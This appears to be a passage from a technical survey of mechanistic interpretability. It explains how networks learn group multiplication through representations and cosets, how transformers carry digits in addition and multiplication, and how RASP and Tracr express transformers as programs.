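A representation assigns a matrix R(g) to every element g so that the matrices multiply as the elements do, which means R(a)R(b) = R(ab). For three cards, put the positions 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every shuffle then rotates or reflects the triangle, so we can write it as a 2 × 2 matrix. If a swaps the first two cards and b swaps the last two, the product is

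$$R(a)R(b)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

This is a rotation by 120°. It moves the last card to the front and the others back one position, which turns ABC into CAB, as above.

The triangle matrices are an irreducible representation, meaning they do not split into smaller independent blocks. The group has two other irreducible representations, both with 1 × 1 matrices. The sign representation is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, and the trivial representation is 1 for every shuffle.

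The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the triangle, the character is 2 for the identity, −1 for the two rotations and 0 for the three swaps. In any representation, no element has a larger character than the identity.

In modular addition, the number a becomes a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles, and the trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ. Each key frequency of an addition network therefore corresponds to a different irreducible representation.

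### Scoring answers by the trace

Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm looks up the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(R(a)R(b)R(c^{-1})\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,R(abc^{-1})$$

If $c = ab$, then $abc^{-1}$ is the identity and the trace of $R(abc^{-1})$ is as large as it can be. For modular addition, this trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice the clock algorithm's score. The matrices $R(c^{-1})$ can be fixed output weights, so the only difficult step is multiplying $R(a)$ by $R(b)$.

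For the two swaps above, the scores are as follows.

| Answer c turns ABC into | Triangle | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **CAB** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
| BCA | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| BAC, ACB or CBA | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sign alone leaves three answers tied. The triangle is enough to identify the right answer, with a lead of 2, and adding the sign increases that lead to 3, just as extra frequencies increase the lead when the task is addition.

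The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied combined elements of $S_5$. It had separate embeddings for a and b and one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Its logits matched the characters of only two representations: the sign representation and the "standard" representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices and is the five-item equivalent of the triangle. Together these explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part cut the loss by 70%. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which equals the number of matrix entries in the two representations (16 + 1).

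The neurons also separated by representation, with 7 for the sign, 119 for the standard representation and 2 that were never active. Deleting the part of their activations that matched the standard matrices R(ab) raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing. But that part made up only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation. About 77% came from R(a) or R(b) separately, and another 12% did not match R(a), R(b) or R(ab). Deleting everything except the R(ab) part did not change the loss, so the output weights must not use the rest. The experiment shows that the layer's output contains the product, but not how a ReLU layer multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices. Nanda and colleagues' account of addition also leaves the multiplication step unexplained.

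Chughtai and colleagues repeated the main measurements on seven groups, using both plain networks and transformers. Keeping only the terms that appear in the algorithm lowered the average loss for all three permutation groups they tried. For transformers that added modulo 118, it raised the loss from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255. The algorithm is therefore a less complete description of what networks learn on cyclic groups, the case it was meant to generalize.

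### Detecting where one card goes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation, and explained it using cosets instead. The shuffles of five cards that leave the last card in place form a subgroup of $S_5$. One of its cosets contains every shuffle that moves the card in position 5 to position 1, another contains every shuffle that moves it to position 2, and so on.

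The combined shuffle ab applies b first, then a. Shuffle b moves the card in position 5 to some position i, and shuffle a moves the card in some position j to position 1. So ab moves the card in position 5 to position 1 exactly when i = j. Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that detects this, with input weights that depend only on i and j.

| Position | Weight for a, if j is this position | Weight for b, if i is this position |
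|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two weights sum to zero if i = j and to a nonzero number otherwise. A ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero when the card goes from 5 to 1. Otherwise one of them is active, and its output weights lower the logits of all the answers that would move the card from 5 to 1, relative to the rest.

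With five cards there are 25 such detectors, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions. Each possible answer specifies where all five cards go. The correct answer loses no points because every card is in the right place, while a wrong answer misplaces at least two cards and loses points for each.

The sign neurons work the same way, with the even and odd shuffles as the two cosets. The weight is 1 for an even a and −1 for an odd a, with the signs reversed for b. The sum is zero exactly when ab is even. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

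To find out how common coset neurons are, researchers searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ and all 1,455 of $S_6$ for the one that best fitted each neuron. They added up the variance within each coset and divided by the neuron's total variance, so a neuron with a constant value on each coset scores 0. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. Some neurons used less obvious subgroups than those that keep one of the permuted items in place, such as a subgroup with 20 elements. Removing every neuron that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

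They also intervened on the circuit by reversing the signs of its weights. Doing this for one input reduced accuracy to 0%, but doing it for both left accuracy at 100%, as expected if the circuit uses the detectors. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they consider strong evidence that the network does not multiply matrices. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same replacement also worked in He and colleagues' addition networks, which have no exact cosets because their modulus is prime.

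### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The three-card example shows why the logits could not settle the question. Suppose an answer loses one point for each false claim it makes about where a card goes. The correct answer, CAB, then scores 0, ABC and BCA score −3, and the other three answers score −2. These scores are the triangle's characters minus 2.

This is true for any number of cards. The number of cards that c and ab send to the same place equals the number that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which is 1 plus the character of the standard representation at $abc^{-1}$. A network that counts matching cosets therefore produces the same logits as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace, apart from a constant that does not affect the answer.

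The embeddings are just as ambiguous. A weight that depends only on where the last card goes, and averages to zero over the five positions, is a weighted sum of entries of the standard matrices. Coset weights therefore resemble a lookup table of matrices. For the same reason, ablating a representation also deletes the coset detectors, so the resulting damage doesn't show which account is correct.

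Stander and colleagues looked for places where the accounts differ. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons whose subgroups were different but equivalent, such as the permutations that keep card 1 in place and those that keep card 5 in place, the average was −0.2%, even though such neurons often use the same representation. This is good evidence that grouping neurons by coset is more useful, but it doesn't explain why each neuron used only one representation, since a function that is constant on cosets can combine several.

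### A combined account and its proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. They found that each circuit uses a small set of vectors that the matrices R(g) merely rearrange. For three cards these are the corners of the triangle, and for five they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors v and v′ in the set, with these weights for a, b and c:

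$$v^\top R(a)\,u,\qquad -u^\top R(b)\,v',\qquad -v^\top R(c)\,v'$$

Here u is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. Each weight is a combination of entries of R, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The weight also depends only on which vector a moves onto v, or where b moves v′, so it is constant on cosets. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above are like the positions of the five vectors along u.

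Adding up the neurons and relabelling the pairs gives

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = -\sum_{s,s'} s^\top R(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,s'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u^\top(s-s')\big)$$

where s and s′ run over the same set of vectors. For the correct answer, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ is the identity. The product $s^\top s'$ is then largest when s = s′, but the ReLU makes those terms zero, so they cost nothing. A wrong answer moves some vector s′ onto a different vector s. The large product then comes with a ReLU that can be positive, and the answer loses points. The formula makes the ReLU's role explicit, which neither earlier account had done in full.

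The formula also makes accuracy easier to prove. Its logits depend only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so the correct answer leads the runner-up by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs, and running an idealized network once is enough to find that margin. Wu and colleagues then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than the possible error, the real network must be right.

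They tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$, whose accuracy averaged 100% when tested on every input. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosets alone | 0% |
| Combined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Combined account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% |

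The combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but gave no useful guarantee for about half. In many of the failures, u varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The networks with a varying u also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution.

The 0% for cosets does not refute the coset account, because a proof has to assume the worst about everything an explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm and got results in the same direction, so the interventions are weak support for cosets. The combined account is the best available for the networks it covers, but it covers only about half of the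 networks trained on one group.

### Which representations a network learns

Chughtai and colleagues used group tasks to test the universality hypothesis. They distinguished weak universality, in which networks share a family of possible circuits, from strong universality, in which they learn the same circuits. They trained 50 networks on $S_5$, varying only the random seed. Most learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard one, but some learned more, and the selection varied. No network learned the representation with 6 × 6 matrices. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than plain networks despite having more parameters. They concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and contradicts strong universality. Later disputes about the mechanism don't affect the conclusion about strong universality, because both sides agree on which representations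 appear in the weights.

The selection is partly systematic. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, but networks learned the standard representation much more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign, although both have 4 × 4 matrices and the second performs better for weights of the same total size. Wu and colleagues explain this by the size of the smallest usable set of vectors, which is 5 for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit therefore takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Ordering all the representations by the size of this set reproduces the order of their popularity.

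The order in which networks learn representations is also somewhat regular. In the main $S_5$ network, the sign appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. The sign only determines which half of the group contains the answer, so it is easy to learn but can't solve the task. Gu and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on 64-element groups, some of them non-commutative, learned a coarse part of the answer before the exact answer.

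Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, derived an order of learning for two-layer networks that start from tiny weights and multiply k group elements in a row. If each element has its own one-hot input, a representation with real n × n matrices attracts neurons with a strength proportional to

$$n^{-(k-1)/2}$$

For k = 2, a representation with 4 × 4 matrices has half the strength of the sign representation, and for k = 6 it has 1/32 of the strength. Marchetti and colleagues regard this as a form of strong universality that was hard to see in earlier experiments because those used only two elements. Their theory predicts the order in which the network learns representations, but it also predicts that the network eventually learns every representation the task needs. It does not explain why a network trained on pairs stops at two representations or why results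 differ between seeds.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for any finite group, each squaring neuron trained on the complete table ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate) with probability one. Its weights take the form $v^\top R(g)u$, up to taking the real part, which is the form Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks. The theorem does not require $v$ to come from a small set that the matrices rearrange, so it does not fully explain the cosets. It also does not predict which representations a particular run will select, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover this only after training.

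### Polygons and longer products

A dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. The triangle's dihedral group is equivalent to the six shuffles of three cards. The groups of larger polygons are non-commutative but still close to modular addition. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found that neurons in plain networks trained on these groups respond to cosets and to the approximate cosets known from modular addition.

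The 2026 conference paper *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* extends this to transformers. It reports that both architectures learn the same algorithm, in which each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a class of elements and the logits combine the clusters. The number of clusters grows only logarithmically. The paper conjectures that networks divide up every group multiplication task this way. The coset circuits in $S_5$ fit that description, since each detector rules out one class of answers, but the conjecture remains unproved.

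Longer products show the limits of a single hidden layer. For a cyclic group, Marchetti and colleagues' exact solution needs

$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\Big\lfloor\frac{|G|}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

neurons, where |G| is the number of elements. With ten elements, that is 30 neurons for a product of two and 1,120 for a product of six. The layer has to combine all the elements at once, and most of the neurons are there to cancel unwanted terms.

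A recurrent network can avoid this growth by multiplying one element at a time, and a deeper network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, using about log k layers. Marchetti and colleagues constructed weights for both networks. They also trained recurrent networks on a commutative group and found that the weights connecting one step to the next fell roughly into separate blocks, one for each representation, as in their construction. This is only partial evidence that training finds the step-by-step solution, and long products of permutations are a harder test.

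## Adding and multiplying numbers with many digits

A network that adds modulo 113 outputs its answer as a single token. Ordinary addition of long numbers produces a sequence of digits, and each digit can depend on every column to its right.

The sum 55555 + 44446 is a hard case. The units give 5 + 6 = 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. In every other column, 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 10 with the carry, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 100001. If the second number ended in 4, nothing would carry and the answer would be 99999, so the units determine even the first digit of the answer. People start with the units, but a transformer that writes numbers in the usual order has to produce the first digit before the others.

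### Digit sums, carries and nines

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer, with three attention heads, that adds five-digit numbers. The model was trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorized the answers to the rest.

Their account breaks addition into three tasks for each column. The first is to add the two digits modulo 10. The second is to detect a carry, which happens when the digits sum to 10 or more. The third is to detect a sum of exactly 9, because such a column passes on any carry it receives. If $D_i$ and $D'_i$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units at i = 0, the thousands digit of the answer is

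$$A_3 = (D_3 + D'_3 + c) \bmod 10$$

where c is 1 if $D_2 + D'_2 \ge 10$, or if $D_2 + D'_2 = 9$ and $D_1 + D'_1 \ge 10$. Otherwise c is 0.

Each head supplies one part of this formula. One adds the thousands digits, another determines whether the hundreds digits produce a carry, sum to nine, or do neither, and the third detects whether the tens digits produce a carry. The MLP layer combines the results. At the next token, all three heads move one column to the right to calculate the next digit in the same way.

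The evidence is strongest for the head that adds. Replacing its output with an average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing this to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer stores the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations it can receive, but they did not test this. They also found that the network calculates the first two digits of the answer somewhat differently, in a way they could not fully explain.

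Each answer digit had its own training curve. The network learned the leading digit fastest, since it is always 0 or 1. The units digit, which needs no carry, also soon reached a low loss. For the middle digits, the loss fell on sums without carries before it fell on sums with carries. This makes sense because a carry is of little use until the digit sum is right. The loss on sums with nines stayed noisy.

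Learning one digit can depend on learning another. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks also failed to learn the lower digits. They suggest that networks first learn the correlations that are easiest to find. The leading digit of each input helps predict the leading digit of the sum, but no single input digit helps predict the lower digits.

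### A failure the algorithm predicts

The formula for $A_3$ covers only two columns to the right, so it misses a carry that has to pass through two or more columns whose digits sum to 9. Applied to every column of 55555 + 44446, it gives 099001 instead of 100001. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and confirmed that the network had high loss on sums such as 445 + 555.

The formula also predicts how often the network fails. With random digits, a column produces a carry by itself with probability 0.45 and sums to 9 with probability 0.1. In a five-digit sum, the carry can start in any of the three lowest columns, so the failure rate should be 3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 1.35%. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained another one-layer network of this kind and counted 12,621 errors in a million sums, or 1.26%, which is close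 to the prediction if those sums were random. A network that detected carries but ignored nines would fail about 17% of the time.

The mechanism shows that the network's errors are concentrated on a particular kind of sum, which it will keep getting wrong. From the accuracy of nearly 99% alone, one could easily assume the errors were random.

### Resolving the carry with a second layer

Quirke and colleagues tried to fix the one-layer network by adding heads and training it on more sums with long carries, but neither change lowered the loss. The smallest network that clearly improved on it had two layers with three heads each. Two-layer networks trained with added examples of long carries and other rare cases made at most three errors per million on numbers of up to 13 digits. The team trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors per million.

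The algorithm they propose gives each column one of three values:

$$T_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_i + D'_i \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{if } D_i + D'_i \le 8\\ U & \text{if } D_i + D'_i = 9\end{cases}$$

U means that the carry is still uncertain. The units have no column to their right, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. To combine two neighbouring values, the algorithm keeps the left one unless it is U, and then it takes the right one. For 55555 + 44446, the values are U, U, U, U and 1, which combine to 1, so the leading digit of the answer is 1. The algorithm can combine the values from left to right, the order in which the network reads the digits.

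All 27 accurate networks that could add had components for every task the algorithm requires. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 nodes (a node is a head or MLP layer at one token position) and replaced the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random nodes. They also patched activations in four networks and found that changing only the deciding carry changed the answer digit it should and no others.

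The timing fits less well. The algorithm resolves every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but in the networks the resolved carry became readable only later, as they wrote the answer. The experiments also do not show which head, if any, selects the deciding column.

Subtraction works in much the same way, with borrows instead of carries. A column needs a borrow if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit. If the two are equal, it needs one only if the column to its right does. Quirke and colleagues copied 48 nodes from an addition network into a larger network, then trained the larger one on both operations. The trained network used 42 of those nodes for addition and 40 for subtractions with positive answers.

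Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer networks that output all the digits of a three-digit sum at once split the task in a similar way. The first layer adds the digits in each column, a head in the second layer helps determine which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP layer adds the 1. With that MLP layer deleted, accuracy was about 90% or higher on digits that needed no carry, but 14% or lower on digits that did. Adding 1 to the wrong digits corrected virtually all of them, which is direct evidence that the layer adds the carried 1.

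### Partial products

Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition once a network looks up logarithms, but this doesn't supply the digits of an ordinary product. Write the two numbers as digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, again counted from the units. Column k of the product adds every partial product $a_ib_j$ with i + j = k, together with the carry from the column before:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \Big\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \Big\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10$$

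For 12 × 34, the running sums $\hat c_k$ are 2 × 4 = 8, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Their last digits are 8, 0 and 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle column can have as many as four partial products to add, and the carry can reach 35.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. They wrote the units first, so digit order was not the obstacle. After ordinary training, the network still got only about 1% of products right, although it got 81% of individual digits right. It learned $c_0$ (the units digit of the answer), $c_1$ and $c_7$ (the leading digit) early and $c_2$ later, but never $c_3$ to $c_6$. A 12-layer network did no better. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, the network's predictions for the middle digits did not respond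 to all the input digits that determine the correct values.

The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy with a training method described in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). The method trains a network to write out its intermediate steps, then removes them a little at a time. For 12 × 34, the network starts by writing 84 + 063 and then the answer, 804, which are 48 + 360 and 408 with the digits of each number reversed. Training then drops the 8, then the 4, and so on, until the network has to give the answer directly. Deng and colleagues used the method to teach GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. With ordinary training, it reached 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones.

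### Storing and retrieving partial products

Bai and colleagues traced how the successful network gathers the digits it needs. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of input digits at a time and stores the result at the current token position. The second layer then collects the pairs it needs from those positions. The main pairs for $c_2$ are as follows.

| Position where the first layer stores them | Pairs of digits | Needed for |
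|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2$ and $b_0$ | Column 2 |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ | Column 2 |
| $c_0$ | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ | The carry from column 1 |

The only other product that affects $c_2$ is $a_0b_0$. Its effect is small, and it is unclear how information about it reaches $c_2$. Bai and colleagues describe the first layer as storing partial products, but a head's output is a weighted average of two digit vectors. This average identifies the pair of digits without multiplying them, and they do not trace where the multiplication happens.

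The digit vectors are close to a sum of a few waves that repeat every ten steps. Six waves, including the constant, explained a median of 84% of the variance in the embedding and 99% in the final layer. They would explain only about 56% of the variance in random values.

A simple linear readout recovered the running sum $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. This suggested a repair. Bai and colleagues kept ordinary training but added a second loss that rewards two heads in the second layer for representing the running sum:

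$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (z_k - \hat c_k)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is a linear readout from one of the heads, and the average is over both heads and all eight digits. With this extra signal, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. Some of its attention patterns resembled the ones above, but one head attended to all the necessary digits at once, so the mechanism wasn't exactly the same.

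The repair is good evidence that the failed network was missing the running sum, but weaker evidence about why ordinary training does not learn to compute that sum, because the extra loss supplies a number whose last digit is the answer.

### How general the failure is

Other researchers have avoided the failure without supplying the running sum. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found that a one-layer transformer got no products of two five-digit numbers right. A deeper network got 79.1% right, and a deeper network that wrote the units first got 99.9% right. The 12-layer network above still failed, so size and digit order can't be the whole explanation. The amount of training data may matter, since Bai and colleagues reused 80,800 examples, while Qiu and colleagues generated theirs at random.

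Qiu and colleagues also showed that much of the difficulty comes from overlapping partial products. When the multiplier had two non-zero digits, their one-layer network got 16.8% of products right if those digits were at opposite ends, but only 5.2% if they were next to each other.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes the difficulty to the layout instead. Wei arranged all the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six bits, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits long. This shows that the steps after computing the partial products can all be local. But the network had much less to discover than one that sees only the digits and the answer, because the grid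 already contained the partial products and the training data included the correct next state at every step. Five other networks, including transformers, failed on longer numbers in the same grid.

A much smaller change of layout can also help. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with the leading digit first. Putting a space between digits raised accuracy from 1% to between 78% and 89%, depending on the random seed, though they ran the version without spaces only once. They suggest that a space gives the network a position where it has no digit to represent and can prepare the next digit.

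In the spaced network, the carry into a column appears as an angle on a ring, at the space just before that column's digit. Satariyan and colleagues tested this by patching the vector at that space from a run with a carry of 5 into a run with a carry of 10. They matched the column's partial products in the two runs as closely as possible. For column 3, the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. The test can't distinguish the carry from the column's total, so the vector might hold the total instead. The network's remaining errors are almost always off by one, which is what a small error in the angle would produce.

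## Writing transformers as programs: RASP, Tracr and decompilation

Most of the algorithms described so far take a fixed number of inputs, so a formula can express them. But a transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a word has to handle words of any length, applying the same weights at every position. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language for such computations. It contains only operations that a transformer can carry out, so a RASP program is also a plan for a transformer.

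### Select, aggregate and elementwise functions

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. For "hello", these are h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise function changes each entry separately, as an MLP layer does. Doubling the positions, for example, gives 0, 2, 4, 6, 8.

Select determines which positions each position attends to. It compares a value at each position with a value at every position and records the results in a square table of true and false. If it tests for equal tokens in "hello", the row for each l marks both l's, and every other row marks only its own letter. For each row, aggregate then averages a sequence's values over the marked positions. Averaging the position numbers with this table gives 0, 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, because the l's are at positions 2 and 3.

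Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head. They are the only way to move information between positions. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. RASP also has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

RASP can use an average to count the tokens a position selects if the input begins with a special start token. When the position selects the start token and w other tokens, averaging a sequence that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere gives 1/(1 + w), and an elementwise function can recover w from that. For example, if each position selects the tokens that match its own, each l in "hello" selects two l's and the start token, so the average is 1/3 and the count is 2.

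### The most frequent character

Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that lists the distinct characters of a string from most to least frequent. For "hello", it works as follows.

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of this character | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Has it occurred earlier? | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Sorting key | −1 | −1 | −2 | 19,998 | −1 |
| Number of smaller keys | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

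The key is minus the count, plus 20,000 for a repeated character, which sends repeats to the end. Each position then counts the keys smaller than its own, with earlier positions winning ties. This number is the character's place in the output. A final select and aggregate moves every character to its place, with a padding symbol for the repeat, and the result is l, h, e, o and padding. (The keys in the published listing have the opposite sign, which would put the repeats first and contradict the sample output.)

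This program needs three layers: one to count characters and find repeats, one to count smaller keys, and one to move the characters. Weiss and colleagues predicted the transformer size needed for each of eight tasks and trained four transformers of that size per task. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on this one. With one fewer layer, average accuracy on this task fell from 93.9% to 84.0%.

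A program can predict the right network size without describing what the trained network does. The trained attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one of the eight tasks, counting characters with a start token. When Weiss and colleagues trained a network for longer and rewarded it for copying the program's attention patterns, it reached 99.9% on the most-frequent task. This shows that a transformer can learn the program, but it is weak evidence that one would do so without being shown the patterns.

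### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues derived the number of layers and heads but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that produces the weights. Their main example is a program that calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. It checks whether each token is x, selects every position up to and including the current one, and averages the results of the check over those positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

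Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and what each one depends on.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. It turns each elementwise function into an MLP block and each select and aggregate into an attention head. An MLP block for a function of discrete values is a lookup table.
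4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the result of the check and one holds the answer. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes the weights on unselected positions negligible. If a position selects nothing, the head attends from that position to the start token.

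The most-frequent program needs some rewriting before Tracr can compile it. To find repeats, it selects positions that have the same character and also come earlier, but Tracr does not support such combined conditions. The programmer can instead compare character-position pairs, but the network then needs a dimension for every possible pair, which is 2,600 dimensions for 26 letters and 100 positions.

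### Networks with a known answer

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers can check the circuit a method finds against the program the network was compiled from. They usually can't check a circuit found in a trained network this way, because the true mechanism is unknown. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues used Tracr in 2023 to evaluate an automatic search for circuits. Lindner and colleagues also suggest replacing part of a trained network with a compiled part to test whether researchers have understood the part they replaced.

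But compiled networks are much easier to read than trained ones. Each program variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream throughout the network, whereas trained networks probably use the same dimensions for several features. RASP attention is also all-or-nothing, and a RASP program can't express a component that only makes some outputs a little more likely. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement for a method. A method that fails on them might still work on trained networks, because it might depend on properties that only trained networks have.

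To make the networks more realistic, they tried compressing the residual stream. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix to map the stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The example above needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. The compressed network stopped representing the tokens a, b and c, which affect the answer only by not being x, and stored position information in overlapping directions.

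Compressing a network compiled from a sorting program changed how it computed its output. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one represented the position as a single quantity. Compression made the network more realistic, but the program no longer described its computation exactly, so it lost the known ground truth that made it useful.

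*InterpBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, addresses this problem by training networks to implement a known circuit. During training, they patch activations and reward the network when its output changes as the circuit's would. They also train everything outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the network is still trained to implement a circuit chosen in advance.

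In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers to learn algorithms from data, but restricted the architecture so that the trained networks could be converted into readable code. Their transformers have discrete variables and discrete attention, and each head's output gets its own place in the residual stream instead of being added to the rest. Lai-Dang and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since trained other variants. An unrestricted transformer might learn a different program from the same data.

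### Rewriting a trained transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from transformers trained in the usual way. It uses a dialect of RASP called D-RASP, in which select produces numerical scores and aggregate takes a softmax-weighted average. D-RASP can therefore express the uneven attention of a real transformer.

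They first rewrite the whole network as a program. At the first layer, the vector at position i is the sum of a token part and a position part:

$$x_i = W_E t_i + W_P e_i$$

Here $t_i$ and $e_i$ are all zeros except for a 1 that marks the token or the position. The attention score from position i to position s is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$. Multiplying this out gives four terms, for token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first is

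$$t_i^\top\,\big(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\big)\,t_s$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount that a pair of tokens contributes to the score. It is much easier to interpret than $W_Q$ or $W_K$, whose rows and columns have no obvious meaning. Each of the four terms becomes a select line in the program.

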